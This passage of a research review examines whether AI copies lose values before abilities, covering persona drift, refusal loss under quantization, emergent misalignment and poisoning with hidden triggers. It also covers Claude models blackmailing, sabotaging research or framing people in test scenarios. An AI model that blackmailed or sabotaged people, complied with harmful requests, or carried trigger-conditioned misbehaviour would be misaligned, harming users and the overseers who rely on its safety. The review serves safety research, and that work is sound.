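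Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They located each reply by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread within its own. The same regions appeared when they repeated selected debates with different random seeds, and a similar pattern appeared when they didn't assign the copies opposing sides.

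After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. When they weren't assigned sides, their opinions levelled off at different points instead of becoming ever more extreme. For example, Grok 4.1 stayed fairly supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint.

A copy's behavior can settle into a stable state that isn't a good one. Ko and Geiping describe an earlier finding by Anthropic about conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". This state is stable but far from how a helpful assistant behaves. A developer would need to know what state a copy settles into, as well as whether it settles.

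Where a model ends up in a long conversation also depends on the other party. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. Some models softened their assigned positions, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. The behaviour of a copy of the hospital administrator that negotiated with other companies' models all day could therefore depend partly on which models they were.

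### Drift without a first mistake

Unlike compounding error, drift from fading instructions can begin without a first mistake. In Ding's main experiment, most of the models had written none of the transcript, so their drift could not have started with their own earlier errors. The effect resembles self-conditioning on errors, but the context in this experiment was mostly competent programming.

This limits what the earlier proofs can guarantee, because they assume that the demonstrator's recordings are as long as the copy's runs. If the administrator's records consist of short exchanges, a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how the copy will behave at the hundredth turn of a conversation, even if the copy has so far said exactly what the administrator would have said. The natural remedies are longer demonstrations, reminders and fresh starts, rather than examples of recovery from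 mistakes.

Drift can also compound. A lonely user who gets an unusually intimate reply may confide more in the next message, which moves the model further from the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, but they point out that this message itself depends on the conversation so far. Even a model unaffected by earlier messages could drift steadily if its replies led the user to push harder each time.

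### Whether values move as well

Persona drift doesn't necessarily change a model's values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) measured a value more directly. They told two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, to answer as a person who strongly values benevolence or as one who strongly rejects it. The models then answered 100 questionnaire items in a row with no further instruction. To score the benevolence of each answer, the researchers used a language model to rank it against reference texts. They repeated each run 50 times with the questions in a different order.

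In both conditions, the answers gradually moved towards neutral. The rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster than the support for it. This is quite an indirect test of the models' own values, because the answers changed as the effect of an instruction given once at the start wore off. Kim and colleagues ran the long test only with strong instructions for or against benevolence, so it doesn't show whether an uninstructed model would keep its usual level of benevolence for 100 turns.

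Answers to direct questions may also understate how much behaviour changes. Leins and colleagues describe earlier work in which models kept answering questions about themselves in character even though their unprompted behaviour had drifted.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's existing preferences respond to pressure from both a user and the researchers. They wrote ten scenarios that set either self-direction against security or universalism (concern for everybody's welfare) against power. In ten-turn conversations, a simulated user pushed for one value while the researchers steered the model towards the same value or its opposite, using either instructions or direct changes to the model's activations.

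Liscio and colleagues tracked values with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to texts that people had labelled with values. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher about 83% of the time. In a conversation, the probe is applied to the model's state after the whole exchange, so its scores might partly reflect which values the user has been talking about. Liscio and colleagues didn't check these scores against human judgement.

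With no steering, all three models in the study leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user argued for a value, the models tended to shift towards it. Arguments for power could outweigh their fairly weak preference for universalism, but arguments for security only weakened their stronger preference for self-direction. When the user and the steering favoured opposing values, the side that matched the model's original preference won in 39 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons cover only three models and two value conflicts, so they provide less independent evidence than the number suggests.

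Some rapid changes did not show up in the averages. In one condition, the researchers instructed Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. The model's preference for self-direction started at 2.1 standard deviations, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Llama-3.1-8B held steady in the same condition. Directly changing the models' activations led to less reversal than instructions did, but it often made the models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit.

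These results suggest that values from training outlast values from a prompt. If so, a developer who successfully trained honesty into a copy of the administrator could rely on it more than on a line in the system prompt. But Liscio's models only gave advice and Kim's only answered questions, so neither study tested whether the models would act on those values.

### Departure from a character and departure from a person

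The experiments so far compare a model with the character its developers trained or prompted it to have, and the difference between the two can be quite unlike copying error. After an hour with a bereaved family, the administrator would speak more personally than when explaining a rota, and so would an exact copy. Lu's axis might well register that change as drift, so a copy that kept an even tone throughout could score better despite being a worse imitation.

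A study of simulated societies comes closer to a human standard. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona combined a respondent's background with their position on two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Three models played the personas in almost 3,900 discussions of subjects such as water limits for farmers and the cost of university. Each persona took part in about six discussions and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next.

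A language model judged the personas' values from what they said. Between 1.9% and 6.4% of personas changed their value position after the first two discussions, depending on which model played them. In a smaller test with 82 personas and no demographic details, the highest figure was 8.5%. The values seem quite stable, especially since the personas were prompted to reflect on them and allowed to revise them.

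The method makes some drift hard to see, however. Atif and colleagues compared a persona's first two discussions with its whole history, which includes those two, so a change near the end has less effect on the result. A single judgement of a persona's overall position can also miss a small change in priorities.

A larger problem than drift was that more than half of the personas didn't clearly express their assigned values even in the first two discussions. About 44% did with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 32% with Gemma-4-E4B. A persona that starts out inaccurate and doesn't change counts as stable, so low drift is weak evidence that it represents the respondent well.

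The errors also ran in a consistent direction. Only 10% of the personas were assigned a profile that was both traditional and concerned with survival. By the end, the judge placed 18% of GPT-4o's personas in that group, 37% of Gemini's and 39% of Gemma's. Personas with moderate views on both dimensions became rarer with all three models.

Some of this may come from the measurement. The target was each person's answers to ten survey questions, while the judge looked at arguments about farming or retirement, and real respondents might also sound different in a debate than in a survey. But the prompts clearly contributed. Personas instructed to be persuasive were much less likely to express their assigned values, and leaving out the demographic details raised the share of faithful personas to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini.

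## Safety and capability when a trained model is approximated

Developers compress a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Compression slightly alters almost every number stored in the model, whereas a long conversation changes only the model's input. Developers can then ask both versions the same questions, treating the original as the demonstrator and the compressed version as its copy.

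Compressing a trained model is an unusually direct test of whether values or abilities fail first. If a copy trained on recordings turns out worse at honesty than at arithmetic, the recordings may have contained fewer tests of honesty. With compression, a single error affects a finished model that already has both values and abilities, and researchers score both afterwards. The test can't settle whether values or abilities carry over better to new situations, because compression doesn't put the model in new situations. Most of the studies measure refusal of harmful requests, which is only one of the behaviours that a model's values should produce.

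### Rounding, pruning and noise

Developers usually store each of a trained model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own scale. If the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15, the permitted values lie 0.02 apart. A weight of 0.053 becomes 0.05, and no weight changes by more than 0.01. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is 17 times smaller. Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values. Developers can also round a model's activations.

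Pruning sets some weights to zero. One common version removes two weights out of every four, a pattern that some chips can exploit for speed. Adding random noise saves nothing, but it lets researchers vary the size of the error and check whether rounding does anything that other errors of that size don't. (Distillation also produces smaller models, but it trains a new model, so it is a different test.)

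Many of these studies measure ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

### Refusal that fails while the text stays fluent

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven published ways of approximating a model's activations on Llama-3.1-8B, and added simulated noise to that model and nine others. They gave the models 520 harmful instructions and used a trained classifier to judge the replies. The share of harmful instructions that Llama-3.1-8B complied with rose from 0.19%, or one in 520, to 69.23%. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on the model's usefulness as almost nil.

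That description is too generous, because the 69.23% came from simulated noise at the level that produced the most compliance, and perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. The paper's results for TEAL, a real method that saves time by setting the smallest activations to zero, are better evidence.

| Activations set to zero | Perplexity | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.05 | 5% |
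| 25% | 8.09 | 29% |
| 50% | 8.57 | 57% |
| 90% | 206 | near 0% |

At 25%, the model predicts text almost as well as before and carries out more than a quarter of the harmful instructions. In the last row, it can no longer write sensibly, so it can't help anyone do harm. The harmful-compliance rate therefore depends on the model's ability as well as its tendency to refuse, and a low rate can mean that the model is broken.

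The simulated noise also greatly increased compliance in some models with little change in perplexity. Llama-2-7B went from 1.3% to 56.7% compliance while its perplexity moved from 7.84 to 7.91, and Qwen2.5-32B went from zero to 37.5% with a similarly small change. Phi-3-Mini lost far more fluency, with perplexity rising from 6.7 to 24.8.

But perplexity is a lenient test, because a model can write fluent English and still make arithmetic mistakes. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression techniques. They found that Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ, kept 99.9% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 81% on reasoning tests.

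*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits and, separately, with random noise added to the weights at three strengths. It measured ability by average accuracy on 11 tasks. The compliance figures below are for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Change to the model | Task accuracy | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
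| None | 0.678 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.653 | 21.0% |
| Noise, strength 1 | 0.649 | 14.7% |
| Noise, strength 1.5 | 0.623 | 15.7% |
| Noise, strength 2 | 0.599 | 16.7% |

Rounding nearly doubled harmful compliance and cut accuracy by less than 4% of its original value. This comparison slightly overstates how fragile safety is, because a low rate doubles easily. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't carry out is a fairer measure, and it fell from 89.3% to 79.0%, or by about 12%. The 4% figure also understates the loss of ability, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Even so, rounding seems to have weakened refusal more than ability.

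Noise at strength 1 reduced accuracy slightly more than rounding did, but the share of requests not carried out fell by only 4 to 5%, about as much as accuracy. At strength 2, accuracy fell by 12% and that share by 7%. These shares come from HarmBench's own classifier. Liu and colleagues also scored the replies with a second classifier and a check for refusal phrases. By all three measures, noise at strength 1 reduced refusal much less than rounding did. At strength 2, however, the two additional measures show refusal falling somewhat more than accuracy. Whether refusal or accuracy falls more therefore depends on the kind of error, its size and how refusal is scored.

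### Errors of the same size with different effects

Liu's noise differed from the rounding error in size as well as pattern, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) matched the sizes. Kaya gave three small chat models 400 prompts that disguise a request to get past safety training, and compared each model with its 4-bit version.

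Rounding Llama-3.2-3B from full precision to 4 bits reduced the share of disguised harmful requests it carried out from 45.0% to 34.8%. The two Qwen models didn't change significantly. The compressed Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before.

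To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya took the difference E between the rounded weights and the original weights W. Kaya then made six new versions of the model, three by adding E to W with its values shuffled within their groups, and three by adding random noise of the same size instead. The changes in compliance ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and their average, −1.1, was indistinguishable from zero. Adding half the real error (W + E/2) lowered compliance by 5.8 points, a little over half the full effect. So the change came largely from the particular pattern of the rounding error. But six random versions give only a rough idea of what other errors would do, and the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the real effect.

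Yudkowsky expected straight-line distance to be a poor guide to whether a copy was safe, and these results support him for one kind of behaviour. Prediction loss was no better a guide. The model with half the error predicted the original's harmless replies only 0.005 nats per token worse than the original did, a difference that a developer would probably overlook.

The number of bits doesn't reliably predict the loss of refusal either. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusal fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. But Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than three points,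 and Kaya also found no significant change with it in Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar measured quality mostly by how closely an answer resembled a reference text, so some of the ten combinations may have lost abilities that this measure missed.

Tolerance to compression therefore can't be stated as a number of bits. A hospital that tested one 4-bit version of the administrator's copy would learn little about another supplier's 4-bit version of the same copy.

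### Where ethical answers outlast ability

Von Rad and colleagues also scored ethics by testing how well a model judges moral questions, chooses morally appropriate actions, and understands its own role. Their separate safety score combines how well it refuses misuse, resists disguised harmful requests, and answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives each score as a percentage of the uncompressed model's.

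| Model and method | Reasoning | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 81 | 99 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two weights in four pruned | 31 | 72 | 96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | 95 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 99 | 100 | 87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two weights in four pruned | 51 | 92 | 89 |

The pruned rows use a method called Wanda. Ethics scores barely changed at 4 bits and fell under heavy pruning, but in every row the model kept more of its ethics score than of its reasoning score. This is evidence against the idea that values always fail first. Guessing may account for part of the gap, since a model can get many moral questions right by chance but very few mathematics problems.

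Across all 17 combinations of model and method, ethics scores closely followed overall ability, but safety scores did not (rank correlation −0.04). A high safety score can be misleading. The pruned Llama kept 96% of its safety score but answered only 27.6% of questions correctly on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing gets 25%. Some of its safety score probably came from being unable to do what it was asked.

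The form of the test matters too. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, rounded Qwen3-4B to 4 bits and first tested it with multiple-choice questions. Scores fell by 1.7 to 5.0 points on three general tests, by 5.4 on an ethics test and by 3.0 on a social bias test, but rose by 0.4 on a truthfulness test. They concluded that these results were not enough evidence of a gap between values and abilities.

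When the same model wrote its own answers, its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, and with unsafe ones from 14.7% to 19.0%. Its success on ordinary requests fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, so its ability declined too. With 300 prompts per test, chance could easily produce a change as small as the one in unsafe compliance. Rounding with AWQ, also at 4 bits, lowered unsafe compliance to 11.0%. The rise in deception is less likely to be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that it was larger than the rise in unsafe compliance because the deceptive requests were subtler and sometimes morally grey.

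The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows how a damaged model can look malicious. Its recorded compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but 42% of its replies to those requests had become repetitive nonsense. Asked for the meanest possible insult, it rambled about "insinuating" people. Its score on a programming test also fell, from 41.5% to 9.2%, so this case is not evidence that its values failed before its capabilities.

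*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept both its refusals and its abilities when compressed from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.8. Its refusal rate on directly harmful requests rose from 97.9% to 98.4%, and its accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The result may be partly due to the model's size and partly due to the compression format, which stores certain sensitive parts at higher precision.

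Ferrara was more worried about stereotypes in open-ended answers, which refusal tests don't detect. An independent AI judge flagged stereotypes in 24% of answers at 5.2 bits and 27% at 2.8 bits. Ferrara didn't run that test on the uncompressed model, so the results can't show that compression caused the stereotypes. On a second set of prompts, the same judge rated 13.5% of answers as biased at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. If that rise is real, the model kept its refusals while bias, which is less closely monitored, got worse.

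### How much of the change is measurement error

Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after compression. If the search detects 90% of the original model's refusals, the measured refusal rate is 54%. If compression makes the model phrase its refusals less conventionally, so that the search detects only 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 48%, and the model appears less safe only because the search misses more refusals.

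Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write this as

measured refusal = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π),

where π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and c is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If s and c are the same for both versions of a model, a detector that is better than chance can shrink a real change but can't invent or reverse one. If they differ between the versions, it can do both.

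They tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on 520 harmful instructions, and had two people label a sample of 100 responses that deliberately included difficult cases. Their original keyword detector recognised only a third of the refusals to harmful instructions in that sample. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that wasn't in the detector's list. A corrected detector recognised 80% of the refusals.

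The corrected detector showed a 4.7 percentage point drop in refusals after 4-bit rounding. Calibrating against the human labels lowered the estimated drop to 3.6 points and gave a 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance. So of the 4.7 points, 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed, and about 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help. With a better classifier in the calibration, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was 3.0 points.

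The models behind these averages differed widely. According to the corrected detector, four of the eight refused significantly less at 4 bits, one of them by 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more.

The calibrated figure also depends on a strong assumption. Abbas and colleagues sorted every response into four groups by the outputs of the detector and a classifier, then used the human labels to estimate the share of each group that was harmful. They assumed that compression didn't change these shares. A drop of 2.6 points in every group's share would erase the rise in harmful compliance, and an increase of 2.6 points would double it. There are too few human labels to test the assumption, since they are consistent with a change anywhere from −23 to +31 points.

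Errors of this size could explain a change of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain TEAL's 57% or the rise of about ten points that Liu and colleagues found with all three of their measures.

Ability scores can be just as unreliable. One model in the Abbas study had to tell correct answers from invented ones. After 4-bit rounding, its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when the researchers scored each answer by the probability of its words, but fell by 13.6 points when the model had to pick a letter. Any comparison of lost values with lost ability on that test therefore depends on the scoring method.

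### Why refusal might fail first

The usual explanation starts from the fact that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and learns to refuse in a much shorter stage afterwards. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after that later stage. The model's average accuracy on 11 ability tests hardly changed, from 67.2% to 68.0%, while its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, rose from 50.3% to 62.6%.

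They then rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. With the best standard method, ability fell by 2.7 points and the SafetyBench score dropped to 57.5%, erasing about two-fifths of the gain from the later training. Wee and colleagues argue that the effect of safety training is sparse, meaning it is concentrated in the few tokens whose probabilities the later training changed most. Standard methods try to keep the model's overall output close to the original's, and an error in those few tokens has little effect on that overall match.

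The remedy gives extra weight to the tokens on which the pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree most, and steers the rounded model away from the pretrained one on those tokens. The SafetyBench score recovered to 60.1%, while ability stayed about the same. This suggests that part of the safety loss came from what the standard method was designed to preserve. On Qwen2-7B, the remedy raised the score only from 66.5% to 66.8%.

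*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed models, attributes the problem to rounding errors in the small part of the model's internal space that holds safety-relevant information. Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B are consistent with this. Harmful prompts normally produced rather similar activations, with an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. Approximation lowered the average to 0.40, and many of the activations then overlapped with those from harmless prompts.

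Kadadekar tested the internal explanation further and found only partial support. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But the same was true in compressed models that kept refusing, so it doesn't explain why some stopped. Earlier work had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, and that direction barely moved in any of the compressed models, including those that refused far less.

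Ferrara offers a rival account, in which refusal should often survive. Suppose a model refuses by a margin m, meaning that the score for refusing exceeds the score for complying by m. Compression shifts that margin by a random amount with a typical size of σ, which roughly doubles with each bit removed. The chance that a refusal turns into compliance is then

P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is four times σ, about one refusal in 30,000 flips. If m equals σ, 16% do. Removing one more bit raises these chances to 2.3% and 31%. On this account, behaviour that training reinforced heavily has wide margins and looks untouched until the rounding becomes very coarse, while behaviour that training seldom addressed fails early. Ferrara presents this as an explanation that fits the measurements, and hasn't measured the margins.

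Liu's experiments fit the idea quite well. After 100 further steps of safety training on Llama-3-8B, 4-bit rounding raised harmful compliance only from 6.7% to 9.0%. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't carry out fell by about 2.5%, compared with 12% before the extra training. Accuracy fell by nearly 6%, so ability now suffered more than refusal. Refusal may therefore have been fragile in the original model because of how little safety training it had received, or what kind, rather than because of anything special about values.

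Kaya's result is a problem for the simple forms of both accounts. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied less, but it should have complied more if rounding merely wore away a thin layer of safety training. Kaya also found that a particular rounding error pushed many decisions the same way, whereas Ferrara's formula treats the shift as random across prompts.

### What a lost refusal says about other values

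Kaya notes that earlier work also found refusal to be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A small shift there can turn a refusal into an answer without changing what the model would say about the ethics of the request. For example, Reblitz-Richardson's model stopped refusing while its moral judgement score barely changed. Similarly, GPTQ cut the safety score of von Rad's Llama to 84% of the original but left its ethics score at 99%.

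A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its understanding of right and wrong. A steady ethics score is also weak evidence that its conduct is unchanged, because models sometimes take actions they have judged wrong. The rise in Qwen3-4B's compliance with deceptive requests is more direct evidence about conduct, although it covers only deception that somebody asks for.

Compression might affect honesty in the copy of the hospital administrator differently from refusal. If the copy learned honesty from thousands of ordinary decisions, along with how to manage budgets and rotas, its honesty and its administrative skills might share many of the same weights and withstand rounding about equally well. If a developer instead added a rule against false figures in a short final stage of training, that rule might be as fragile as refusal was in Llama-3-8B. The compression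 studies don't test either possibility. To do so, researchers would have to compress such a copy, put it in situations where a false waiting time would earn the hospital money, and count both the false figures and the ordinary accounting errors.

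## Flawed training examples and copies made from other models

Flawed training examples can spoil a copy even when the copying is accurate. If some of the hospital administrator's records contain false figures, an accurate copy will learn to write false figures, and may also learn something broader about the sort of person who writes them. When the demonstrator is another model, its answers may also pass on traits that no reader could find in them.

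### One narrow fault and many kinds of misbehaviour

In the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier, which Jan Betley and colleagues ran in 2025, language models were trained on programming answers that contained security holes and gave the user no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

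Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal. Models trained on the same insecure code apparently also stayed normal when the user had asked for it to teach a class. Only an unrequested security hole suggests that its author means harm.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, while training it on correct advice about the same subjects did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers used 44 test prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

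They also used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

Their explanation, like that of Marks and colleagues, is that later training selects among characters the model learned in pretraining. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss on bad advice, but also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. An error in a few narrow examples can therefore matter much more than it would if the model learned each behaviour separately.

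### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. With code, a mild effect appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The researchers warn against assuming that anything below 25% is safe, since deliberately poisoned data can change a model's behaviour in much smaller amounts.

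Dubiński and colleagues tested bad examples that had something in common. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes with a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and in no other dish. Fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions at any of these percentages.

Questions with a maritime theme drew misaligned answers more often as the share of poisoned recipes rose. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. Asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's, so that test would not have detected the misalignment.

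The same researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered that rate only to 22.3%, and the effect was still visible at 5%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

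These results differ from Wang's partly because the mixtures were different. Wang's good and bad answers responded to the same kinds of request, so the request did little to indicate which sort of answer would follow. In the recipe study, the word "fish" indicated which sort would follow, and training rewards a model for using such clues.

Suppose 5% of the administrator's recorded decisions involve a bonus, and the administrator falsified the figure in all of those and in no others. A copy that lies at random in 5% of its decisions has an average loss of

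−0.05 ln(0.05) − 0.95 ln(0.95) = 0.20 nats per decision.

A copy that lies only when a bonus is at stake has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours it, and it will pass any honesty test that leaves out bonuses. The developer can predict little about its behaviour from the share of bad records without also knowing what those records have in common.

### Repairing or explaining the bad examples

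More training on good examples seems to repair the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 correct health answers instead reduced it to 0.5%. But they tested the model on general questions, without cues from the original training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations, it looked almost normal on ordinary questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python instruction. That rate is low, but a copy making 1,000 decisions a day in that setting would still go wrong about four times daily.

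Requesting insecure code for teaching also did not fully prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question resembled those requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Developers sometimes use a similar idea called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, then remove it before release. Dubiński and colleagues tried this when training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Without the instruction, the model behaved well afterwards. With the instruction restored, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if Qwen3-32B had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For the administrator's copy, this suggests that labelling the false figures in the records would help, but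 that something resembling the label could still bring the behaviour back.

### Harmless examples that shift a model

An objection to some of this research is that almost any odd training data might produce similar scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 conversations that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The conversations contained nothing harmful, but an AI judge rated 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. Training on 200 sensible answers all related to excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples, produced a score of 4.52%. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code.

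Changing the judge and the scoring rule also raised the rate from 3.7% to 12.9% on identical answers from the model with unpopular tastes. The standard instructions describe the researcher as worried that the model might be harmful, which could encourage the judge to find harm.

This is a good reason to ignore differences of a few points between studies, but a less convincing explanation of the larger effects. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment after training on correct advice, and a model trained on a legal dataset scored between 27% and 42% under the scoring rules Gupta and colleagues tried. The recipe study's rates are small enough to doubt, but the same model scored zero on the matching questions without a maritime theme.

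If Gupta's scores do reflect real misbehaviour, a copying error that looks harmless could still affect the copy's values. Other experiments also suggest this. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions one in which outdated names for birds caused an unexpected shift in a model's identity. Dubiński and colleagues used 90 answers about personal matters that fitted Hitler's biography but looked harmless individually, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the 90 answers made up about 3% of the data. When a later question used the same unusual answer format as those 90, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

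All of these experiments train a finished model briefly on a narrow dataset, which may exaggerate the effect the same errors would have in a much larger, more varied dataset. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites researchers who make this criticism and recommend mixing in ordinary data. The recipe results suggest that mixing would hide some of the effect as well as reduce it.

### Values that spread from good examples

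Good examples can also affect behaviour far from the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

They first tried the obvious method, training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant was tempted to misbehave but never did. Although these transcripts closely resembled the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, a reduction of less than a third.

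The researchers then produced answers in which the assistant made the same right choices but also discussed its values and reasons. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%. A different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, so the assistant itself was never tempted. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the rate was 19%.

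In another experiment, the training text consisted of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of it demonstrated the tested behaviour, but training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are relevant to the administrator's records, which mostly show decisions without the reasons for them. If the administrator had also explained why an honest figure was worth losing a bonus, the copy might need far fewer examples and tolerate more errors in them. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether explanations make a copy more tolerant of errors, since they varied the quality of the reasoning and not the share of bad decisions.

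They also acknowledge that their tests cover little. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, warned more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

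Good examples can spread as well as bad ones, though they don't always. A few hundred correct answers about health can suppress misalignment that came from insecure code, while 10,000 transcripts of good conduct can do little to improve conduct in similar scenarios. Wang's account of characters offers one possible reason, which is that examples may spread when they are strong evidence about who is speaking. An assistant that explains why it won't blackmail someone reveals more about itself than one that merely ignores the chance to do so.

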